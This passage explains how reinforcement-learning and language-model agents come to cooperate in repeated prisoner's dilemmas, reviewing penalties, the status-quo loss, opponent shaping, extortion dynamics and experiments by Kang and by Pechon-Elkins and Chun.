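The penalty can also make up for poor evidence. Suppose both players see an alarm that sounds in 20% of rounds after mutual cooperation and in 30% after a defection. In the running example, an alarm this weak cannot sustain grim trigger without the penalty, however patient the players are, but at λ = 1 a δ of 0.83 is enough.

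### When there is nothing to lose

The penalty strengthens a reason to cooperate only where one already exists. Cooperating with a partner that always defects saves no continuation value, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every λ. Likewise, an agent keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator however large λ is.

This is a particular problem for agents that learn from their own rewards. An agent that has met only defection estimates that both moves lead to the same poor future. Its estimated loss of future value from defecting is therefore zero, so the penalty does not help it move towards cooperation.

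The penalty also has no effect on an agent with δ = 0, because such an agent gives later rounds no value. Even at δ = 0.01, λ must be at least 48.5 for grim trigger to work in the running example.

The penalty is also zero in a known last round, because no continuation value remains. By backward induction, agents then do not cooperate in any round, for every value of λ.

### When past cooperation changes the players

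Players can keep cooperating through a known last round if they have come to care about each other by then. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, study games in which each round of cooperation makes defection less attractive. Their examples are parents who share school runs and students who share a room for a year.

In their main model, a player who has experienced t rounds of unbroken cooperation puts weight sᵗ on its own payoff, where s is between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight on the average payoff of all players. Any defection returns everybody to complete selfishness. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator pays the defector 3 and the two players 1 on average, so the player values it at

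3sᵗ + (1 − sᵗ) = 1 + 2sᵗ.

Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to both, so defecting stops being attractive once sᵗ has fallen to 1/2. If s = 0.9, this happens in time for the last round of any game of eight rounds or more. If s = 0.99, the game must have at least 70 rounds. In earlier rounds a defector gains at most 1 and loses at least one round of cooperation worth 2, so cooperation throughout is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. (So is mutual defection throughout, because the players then never learn to care.)

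The λ penalty is weakest at the end of the game, when players have come to care most about their partner. In other games, cooperation can fail in the middle, when too little of the future remains to deter defection and the players don't yet care enough about each other. Milchtaich and Weiss prove that players who would cooperate in the first round and in all late rounds will also cooperate in the middle, provided that the chance of another round never falls in between and no single defector can raise the players' average payoff.

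In a second model, cooperation can fail in the middle of the game. The payoffs stay the same throughout, but the players don't know what defecting earns. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 1 per round. Defecting on a cooperator earns either 0, in which case the game lasts 40 rounds, or 38, in which case it usually ends after 12 to 31 rounds. The two cases are equally likely at the start, and the longer the game continues, the more confident the players become that defecting earns 0. In round 1, defecting is worth 19 on average and cooperating throughout is worth about 31. Cooperating is better in every round except round 15, where defecting is very slightly better, so there is no equilibrium in which the players cooperate throughout.

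Laboratory evidence that players come to care about their partners is mixed. Hardly any experienced players cooperated in the last round of Embrey and colleagues' games, so playing eight rounds with a randomly assigned partner evidently changed few people's preferences. Cooperation did rise in the experiments that Kozitsina and colleagues analysed, but only after the players had socialised, which is a different way of coming to care about a partner from playing repeated rounds.

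### The status-quo loss

In 2020 a group based mainly at Adobe proposed a regulariser built on an imagined future. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called it the status-quo loss. In each round, the agent imagines that both players repeat their last moves κ times before the real game continues. It draws κ at random from 1 to 10. If r is the reward from the last round and G is the discounted return that actually follows, the imagined return is

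Ĝ = r(1 − δ^κ)/(1 − δ) + δ^κ G.

The agent learns by policy gradient, which means that it adjusts the probabilities of its moves in the direction that raises its expected return. Its update has two parts:

change in policy = step size × (w₁ × gradient of the actual return + w₂ × gradient of the imagined return).

The first part makes a move more likely if the return that followed it was better than a baseline. The second part makes the agent more likely to repeat its move from the previous round in the present situation if Ĝ is above the baseline.

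The formula for the status-quo loss implies that it encourages an exploiter to carry on, because the exploiter imagines its partner continuing to cooperate. In the running example with δ = 0.9 and κ = 10, ten imagined repetitions are worth 19.5 to a player who has just exploited its partner and 13.0 to one who has just taken part in mutual cooperation. Badjatiya and colleagues argued instead that the imagined future would make exploitation unattractive, because the long-term loss from mutual defection would outweigh the short-term gain.

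Cooperation must therefore come about through the exploited partner, as another part of their explanation suggests. That player values the imagined repetition at −6.5, so it soon stops cooperating. The exploiter then gets 3 only once and learns from its actual return that exploitation doesn't last.

That still leaves the question of how two defectors return to cooperation. Suppose the baseline is the return that the agent actually expects from the present situation. The imagined return then exceeds the baseline, on average, by

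(r − expected reward per round) × (1 − δ^κ)/(1 − δ).

So the agent becomes more likely to repeat a move that earned more than it now expects per round, and less likely to repeat one that earned less. Agents that start with random moves average 1 point per round in the running example. With that expectation, the effects are:

| Last round | Value of imagined repetition | Imagined return minus baseline | Move that becomes more likely |
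|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exploited its partner | 19.5 | +13.0 | Defect |
| Both cooperated | 13.0 | +6.5 | Cooperate |
| Both defected | 0 | −6.5 | Cooperate |
| Partner exploited the agent | −6.5 | −13.0 | Defect |

The last column is win-stay, lose-shift, which would account for the whole path from exploitation through mutual defection to cooperation. It also suggests that if the agents have defected for so long that they expect 0 per round, the third row's effect disappears and they keep defecting.

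The prisoner's dilemma in the experiments paid −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one player exploited the other. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any δ. But at the experiments' δ of 0.96, defecting against it gains only 0.04 points over two rounds, so a small effect from the regulariser could be enough to sustain it.

Over 20 runs, agents with the status-quo loss averaged about −1.0 per round, which is almost perfect cooperation. Ordinary learners averaged −2.0. Agents using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which anticipate how their partner will learn, averaged −1.2. The status-quo agents also came close to the best score in a repeated stag hunt. In matching pennies they randomised, as they should. In each of the other pairs, one agent came to exploit its partner.

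The Coin Game was a harder test. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but when an agent picks up a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone, which takes many separate moves. Badjatiya and colleagues first used a program to extract two policies from random play, so the agents only had to choose between them. The cooperative policy picked up 8.4% of the other agent's coins, and the selfish one picked up 99.4%. With the status-quo loss, nearly all the coins the agents picked up were their own colour, compared with half for ordinary learners.

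The same agents learned to always defect against a partner with a fixed strategy, whether that partner always cooperated or always defected. They cooperated only with partners that reacted to their behaviour, so they had not become benevolent.

Agents learn to cooperate in these experiments, but no theorem supports the method. Badjatiya and colleagues do not prove that learning converges or that the policies it reaches are an equilibrium. In a short follow-up, *Status-quo policy gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) instead compared the loss to people's preference for the status quo when it does them no harm. Exploited agents imagine more exploitation and switch, while mutual cooperators imagine more cooperation and stay. This explanation fits the formula better. They also gave LOLA agents the same two ready-made policies in the Coin Game.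 The LOLA agents became more cooperative but remained less so than the status-quo agents, so the ready-made policies explain part of the original advantage. The method still requires a choice between exactly two actions.

### Changing the reward of the current round

A designer can avoid relying on the future by making defection less rewarding at once. Agents with δ = 0 can then cooperate too.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) have each agent predict its partner's reply to each move. The agent then estimates how the partner would fare by putting itself in the partner's position and using its own value estimates, and adds w times the result to the move's own value. In a single round of the running example, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3 − w. Against a defector, cooperating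 is worth −1 + 3w and defecting is worth 0. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above c/b, which is 1/3 here.

An agent that always cooperated would be easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues therefore also train a hostile policy, by subtracting the partner's imagined value instead of adding it, and let the agent switch between the cooperative and hostile policies according to how cooperative its partner is. They report that a single such agent can induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise defect. Because the agent switches, these learners can lose future value by defecting. When a partner never reacts, defection causes no such loss for the λ penalty to act on.

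In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) design agents that penalise their partners directly. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its partner. The partner replies with its own average reward minus that figure, and both use the difference to adjust the rewards they learn from. When one agent repeatedly exploits the other, this swaps T and S. In the running example, the exploiter ends up with −1 and the exploited player with 3, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

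Agents could also exchange tokens of a fixed value, but the right value depends on the payoffs. Under Altmann and colleagues' formula, it must be at least 1 in the running example, and at least 3 if all payoffs triple. Swapping T and S works at any scale of payoffs. In their experiments, agents that swapped T and S kept cooperating as the payoffs grew or shrank, whereas agents with fixed-value tokens often stopped.

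Unlike the λ penalty, this makes cooperation a best reply to every partner, but only while both agents follow the protocol. An agent that doesn't apply the adjustment to itself still gets 3 for defecting, and one that sends false reports can cause unjustified penalties. Altmann and colleagues also note that better incentives do not guarantee that learning will converge.

### Penalising dependence on a partner

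When an agent values its future with a partner, the partner can destroy that value. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the agent for this dependence. They define a partner's power over an agent as the amount by which the partner could lower the agent's return with one hostile move before everyone goes back to their usual policies. The agent maximises its ordinary return minus a weight w times the sum of the partner's power over the rounds.

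In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a risky action, which pays 3 if the partner doesn't attack and 0 if it does, and a safe action, which always pays 2. The partner has power 3 over an agent that takes the risky action, because an attack lowers the agent's payoff by 3. If the penalty for the partner's power has weight w, the risky action's penalised value is 3 − 3w, so the agent plays safe when w is above 1/3.

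In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this penalty discourages cooperation. Suppose two players use grim trigger in the running example at δ = 1/2. One defection by the partner replaces a future worth 4 to the agent with a payoff of −1, so the partner has power 5 in every round. If the agent defects first, it gets 3 and ends the relationship, and the partner then has no power over it. With penalties discounted like payoffs, cooperating for ever is worth 4 − 10w and defecting is worth 3 − 3w, so the agent defects once w exceeds 1/7. At δ = 0.9, a w above 0.08 is enough, because a more valuable relationship gives the partner more power.

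Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium exists for any weight in every finite game with a fixed length, including general-sum games. The proof converts the penalised game into one in which an adversary sometimes takes over a partner for a single move. The theorem doesn't imply that the equilibrium is cooperative.

The tests covered only agents that share all rewards. In a cooking game, two agents could use a nearby shared pot, where either could spoil the other's soup, or their own pots further away. At w = 0.25, the penalty cut the partners' power over the two agents from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77, while the team's reward fell from 105 to 94. Losing that much reward is reasonable when a partner may fail or turn hostile. Where interests conflict, the same caution could end cooperation that would have lasted.

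### Counting the partner's future learning

Even a partner that always defects may have future value to an agent if the partner is still learning. Its current policy doesn't react to the agent's moves, but those moves affect what it learns and therefore how it will play later. A learning-aware agent includes this effect when it values the future, whereas an ordinary learner ignores it.

LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates how the partner will update its policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners kept defecting, while LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

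Later work expressed the same idea as a term added to the agent's objective. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula by Duque and colleagues that uses advantages. A move's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent's usual play in that situation. For two players, the learner replaces its own advantage with

own advantage now + βδ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now),

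where β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than usual, it favours moves that benefit its partner. If it has done worse, it favours moves that harm its partner. A partner that learns from its own rewards will then repeat what was good for the agent and drop what was bad.

Calculating the partner's updates requires knowing its policy and how it learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement by letting the agent watch its partner learn. The two play a batch of B games in parallel, the partner updates its policy from all of them, and they play another batch. The agent remembers earlier batches and maximises its reward over the whole series.

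Their Theorem 3.1 gives the gradient of this long-run reward. Each move receives credit equal to

(own reward in the rest of that game)/B + (average reward per game after the partner's next updates).

One move in one game changes the partner's update only slightly, by order 1/B, but the update affects the partner's play in all B later games. Earlier methods gave the current game too much weight relative to the later ones, and they learned to defect in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that the gradient is correct, but not that the agents will cooperate.

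Maximising this long-run reward against an ordinary learner leads to extortion. An extortionate policy gives the partner just enough reason to cooperate and keeps most of the gains. In the running example, suppose an agent always answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only half the time. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.5 points per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting, while the extortionist averages 2.5.

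When two such agents meet, their punishments soon lead to mutual defection and both average 0. But each now faces a partner who responds to cooperation. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's expected help in the next round by 1.5, so patient players have reason to cooperate more. In simulations by Meulemans and colleagues, pairs of agents that had learned to extort ordinary learners went on to cooperate with each other.

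Groups that contained both ordinary and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate even when they started from permanent defection. Permanent defection is otherwise an equilibrium at every value of λ, but including the simpler, ordinary agents eliminated this equilibrium. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because no agent could watch the others change their policies during play.

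The same analysis explains why LOLA agents cooperate if they anticipate only a few of their partner's updates. If they anticipate 20, each acts as though its partner will learn to give in, so each tries to extort the other. Anticipating more of a partner's learning can therefore reduce cooperation, much as longer foresight does in Heller's model.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that agents can learn to cooperate without watching each other's policy updates. They trained neural networks that remember the whole current game. Half the games were against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and the networks had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced. The networks learned to adapt to a partner within a single game, which made them open to extortion, as ordinary learners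 are. Their attempts to extort each other then led to cooperation.

Cooperation depended on this need to adapt. When Weis and colleagues told the networks who their partner was, or removed the fixed strategies, the networks ended up defecting against each other. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfectly rational players would have defected throughout. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good approximation to an endless game for networks as small as theirs. A larger network that learned to recognise the last round might cooperate less reliably.

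## Language-model agents that predict their partner and plan

The networks that Weis and colleagues trained had to infer a partner's type from its moves. A language model can attempt this without any training for the game. It reads the rules and the record of past rounds, predicts the partner's strategy and chooses a response. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents who do this well enough end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result concerns where learning leads, the third sense of "prefer", and it does not guarantee cooperation, because the equilibrium may be mutual defection.

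### Sampling a belief and replying to it

Kang requires an agent to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a probability for each strategy the partner might be using and, after every round, shifts probability towards the strategies that best predicted the partner's move. Its plan must eventually be nearly a best reply to these beliefs, but it may choose badly for a long time before then, and it needs to plan well only after histories that actually occur.

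Kang relaxes economists' usual assumption that agents play exact best replies from the start, because language models often act inconsistently with the probabilities they state. In Kang's model, the agent draws one partner strategy at random before each move, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best reply as if it were certain of that strategy. The most it can lose this way, as a share of the range of payoffs, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, this limit is 0.18, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

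The running example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each of two samplers initially thinks the other plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Each cooperates in round 1 if it draws grim trigger and defects if it draws permanent defection. If both cooperate, each rules out permanent defection and they cooperate from then on. If either defects, both expect permanent defection and defect from then on. Lasting cooperation therefore has probability q². By the formula in the opening section, agents that instead chose the best reply to their whole belief would cooperate whenever q was above about 6%.

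| Initial belief q in grim trigger | Lasting cooperation, exact best replies | Lasting cooperation, samplers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 100% | 81% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% |

From round 2 onward, every pair in the table plays a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they play depends on their initial beliefs and, for samplers, also on chance in the first round.

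### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose every agent meets both requirements and none initially rules out anything that later happens. Kang proves that, for any chosen margin, there is with probability 1 a round after which play always stays within that margin of some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem gives no upper limit on how many rounds this takes. It also doesn't cover a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, but it does cover the running example.

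If a partner reacts only to the last few rounds, the agent does not need unlimited memory, because it has a best reply that depends only on those rounds.

Kang argues that a partner that is also learning still follows one fixed strategy throughout the game, even though its behavior keeps changing. The partner's initial beliefs, its way of updating them and its way of choosing moves together determine how it will respond to every history. The agent has to predict only what this strategy will do along the path that play takes.

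The harder requirement to meet, known as the grain of truth, is that the agent must give some initial probability to what its partner will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this assumption in 1993 to prove that exact best repliers converge to equilibrium. Suppose an agent considers only grim trigger and permanent defection, and meets a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. The partner's cooperation in round 1 rules out permanent defection. If the agent also cooperated in round 1, the partner's defection in round 2 rules out grim trigger. The agent then has no hypothesis left, so it cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

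This requirement can be hard for two learners to satisfy together. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, point out that each learner's beliefs must allow for the other's beliefs, which depend on its own. Kang avoids the problem by assuming that each sampling agent has a finite list of partner strategies that includes the true one.

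### Why agents need some assumption about their partners

An agent that could cooperate with any willing partner would be better, but the running example shows one reason why we can't expect this. Suppose one possible partner plays grim trigger, defecting for ever once the player defects. Another, much like the password machines of Muhammad and Joseph, defects in round 1 and then cooperates for as long as the player does, but only if the player also defected in round 1. If the player cooperated in round 1, this partner defects for ever.

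A player who knew which of the two partners it had could average 2 points per round. Without knowing this, a player has to choose a first move, and either choice permanently rules out that average against one of the partners. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected average of 1 point per round against each.

A learning algorithm can do badly even when its partner forgives past mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek study a game in which two players with identical interests each choose one of N actions, and both score 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. The partner is forgiving if, once the learner commits to an action for good, the learner's long-run average score doesn't depend on what happened before. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is a forgiving partner against which it does worse than it would have done by always playing the best single action.

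Their proof builds the partner to suit the learner:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until it almost certainly has. After that, the partner matches only an action that the learner was unlikely to settle on.
- If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stay with its current action, and plays at random for at least that long before starting to match it. The learner nearly always moves on too early to find out.

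Learners who might do either can still lose about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round, which is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten.

Partners that use ordinary learning rules can cause a similar difficulty. If the learner plays one action for 1,000 rounds and then switches, a partner who replies to the average of all the learner's past moves needs about 1,000 more rounds to respond. The longer the game has lasted, the longer the learner must persist with a new action to discover what it is worth. The partner in the proof, however, knows the learner's algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out that partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program can learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner that is also a program.

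They suggest assuming that partners adapt for a reason, for example only when they expect adapting to earn more than a simpler strategy. Kang instead uses a finite list, which would normally exclude a partner designed to defeat the agent. Kang's theorem also gives a weaker guarantee. An agent that opens with the wrong move against the password partner ends up in mutual defection, which is an equilibrium even though the agent could have earned 2 per round.

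Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, show that a newcomer can fail to cooperate with every member of a population, even if the members are sensible and already cooperate with each other. They study general-sum games of fixed length in which players have private payoffs. Members may recognise each other by an arbitrary sequence of opening moves that the newcomer doesn't know.

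A newcomer that has watched the members play each other can imitate them until play approaches a good outcome, then commit to its part of that outcome. This takes far less data than learning to imitate them for the whole game. It does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, however, because Loftin and colleagues call a player sensible only if no fixed action would have earned it much more against the partner's actual moves. Against a partner that cooperated, always defecting would have earned much more, so a player that cooperated too fails their test.

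### Predicting only the next move

A simpler procedure is to prompt a language model to predict its partner's next move and then choose the best move given that prediction. Elif Akata and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as "social chain of thought". Kang proves that agents who follow it converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game if their predictions become accurate. The same holds for agents who sample a partner strategy but consider only its next move.

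In the running example, these agents have a lookahead of n = 0, so they have nothing to learn and defect from the first round at every value of δ. The result is more informative about games with several stage-game equilibria, where accurate predictions let players coordinate on one.

### When the agent must also learn the payoffs

Kang extends the theorem to agents that don't know their own payoffs. Each agent still sees every move, but it has to learn its payoffs from noisy rewards. It keeps a list of possible payoff tables in addition to its list of possible partner strategies. Before each move, it samples one strategy and one table and plans as if both were correct.

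Suppose the agent still assigns probability u to partner strategies that would change the value of its plans, and probability v to payoff tables that would do so. Its plan is then worse than the best plan by at most 2u + 4v times the range of payoffs. If u and v both shrink to zero, play converges to equilibrium, as before.

This kind of learning can be slow. In Kang's experiments, neighbouring candidate values for a payoff differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, so an agent needs about 37 observations of the same outcome to distinguish two of them at odds of 100 to 1.

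Two agents who cooperate in every round never observe T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Kang argues that they need to learn only the payoffs that matter along the path of play, but the formal condition is stricter. All the payoff tables to which an agent still gives any weight must agree on the value of every plan, including plans to defect. In practice, not knowing T does no harm if no plausible value of T would make defection attractive. In the running example at δ = 0.9, defecting on a grim-trigger partner looks better than cooperating only if T exceeds 20.

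### Experiments with one model and three procedures

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against a copy of itself. Each game was certain to last 200 rounds and then had a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round. There were 20 runs of each game under each of three procedures:

- Direct choice: the model names its next move, with its usual reasoning switched off.
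- Predict, then act: the model predicts the partner's next move and then chooses its own.
- Sample and plan: the model names a strategy that the partner might be following, and a planner works out a reply that takes later rounds into account.

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −5, for which the grim-trigger threshold is 0.4. In Battle of the Sexes, players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In Promo, two brands do best by taking turns running promotions. In Samaritan, a helper is paired with a recipient who would rather not work. In Lemons, a seller is tempted to deliver poor quality.

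Kang first counted how often play in rounds 190–200 matched either a stage-game equilibrium or the cooperative path. All three procedures scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in Lemons. Mutual defection counts as a success in the prisoner's dilemma, so this score does not measure how often the agents cooperated.

In the second experiment, the prompt described a cooperative strategy for each game and told the model to expect it from the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy cooperates, answers exploitation with three rounds of defection and then forgives. Only the cooperative path now counted as success. Direct choice and predict-then-act scored 0% in all five games, and sample-and-plan scored at least 99.5%. The third experiment kept the cooperative prompt but withheld the payoffs, so the agents had only noisy private rewards to learn from. The table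 gives the share of late rounds that followed the cooperative path:

| Game | Sample and plan, known payoffs | Direct choice, unknown payoffs | Predict then act, unknown payoffs | Sample and plan, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Promo | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 5% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
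| Lemons | 100% | 10% | 5% | 75.0% |

When the payoffs were unknown, every late round of the prisoner's dilemma was either mutual cooperation or mutual defection under all three procedures. The planning agents cooperated in about 73% of those rounds and defected together in the other 27%. They had settled into equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but not always the cooperative one.

Direct choice failed completely in the second experiment, even though the game strongly favoured cooperation. A patient player facing at least 200 rounds would do better by trying grim trigger if it believed its partner had even a 1% chance of playing grim trigger and would otherwise always defect. The model defected in the rounds that Kang measured, despite an instruction in its prompt to expect a cooperative partner.

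### How much the list and the prompt contribute

In the sample-and-plan procedure, the language model predicts the partner's strategy, and ordinary code chooses the moves. The model receives a list of strategies, the history of play and an instruction to "strongly expect" the cooperative strategy from its partner, and it answers with the name of one strategy. The code then simulates each listed strategy against the one the model named, and plays the next move of the strategy that earns the most. In the third experiment, code also learned the payoffs.

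So the model can produce cooperation by repeating the name given in the prompt, and the partner's first cooperative moves then seem to confirm it. The instruction raises the belief q towards 1, where even samplers nearly always cooperate. Kang accordingly presents the second experiment as a test of whether agents that already have favourable beliefs can carry out a cooperative strategy.

The instruction was not enough without planning, since the other two procedures also received it. Cooperation in these experiments depended on both the planner, which gave the agents a reason to protect their later payoffs, and the prompt, which selected the cooperative equilibrium from the many possible ones.

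The comparison doesn't show that the model itself reasons better when asked to consider the future, because the planning procedure also has a program choose the move. Letting the model reason normally and choose its own moves would help to separate these effects, as would running the planner without the cooperative instruction and reporting how often the agents cooperate. Kang's program can also infer the partner's strategy without the language model, and running it that way would show what the model adds.

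The contents of the list matter too. To check that agents can identify their partner, Kang uses a list of eight strategies for the prisoner's dilemma: grim trigger, always defecting and six fixed cycles of cooperation and defection. While both players cooperate, a partner following any strategy on the list except grim trigger would defect by round 4, so the agent soon eliminates the other seven. Kang leaves out unconditional cooperation because a partner who follows it behaves exactly like a grim-trigger player until somebody defects.

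Including unconditional cooperation could ruin cooperation between samplers. Suppose that in the running example each agent assigns 90% probability to grim trigger and 10% to unconditional cooperation. Mutual cooperation never changes these beliefs. In each round, each agent has a 10% chance of drawing unconditional cooperation, and its best reply is then to defect. On average, the agents cooperate for about four rounds before one of them defects.

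Agents that responded to their whole belief would keep cooperating. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 20 points, while always defecting earns 5.7. Kang's guarantee for sampling agents therefore depends on the list having no such lookalikes. The experiments could use a broader list than the one Kang checked.

### A hidden horizon and missing replies

A second set of experiments, which used no planner, found much more cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven language models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models could exchange messages, including promises.

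The first version of the paper, from March 2026, described games of random length with a known maximum of 15 rounds. With a known maximum, backward induction implies defection in every round, so the models' cooperation looked like a departure from rational play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later checked the transcripts and corrected the description. Every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts showed the current round number but gave no information about when the game would end.

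Given the correction, the experiment cannot show whether the models would have cooperated in a game of known length. Backward induction does not apply without a known end, and conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium if the models think another round is likely enough.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that their software had recorded empty replies as defections. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often reached its 1,024-token limit before answering, and 1,498 of its 1,920 recorded moves were empty replies. Someone comparing the raw results could have concluded that Kimi K2 usually chose to defect.

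| Rounds | Cooperation, valid replies only |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.5% |
| 9–10 | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 89.5% |

Counting the empty replies lowered recorded cooperation to 76%. Among the valid replies, cooperation did not collapse near the end, whereas it did among the students in Embrey and colleagues' study, who knew which round was the last.

These models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, but Qwen never cooperated in the late rounds of Kang's second experiment when it chose its moves directly. The two experiments used different models, payoffs and prompts, and only one allowed messages, so it is unclear which of these differences affected cooperation.

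Wording alone can have a large effect on how a language model plays. In a separate bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its weak hands under the original description and on 65–67% under the other two, while Claude Haiku stayed at about 59% under all three. They did not repeat this test in the prisoner's dilemma, but Kang cites earlier repeated-game experiments in which small changes to the prompt disrupted cooperation between language models.
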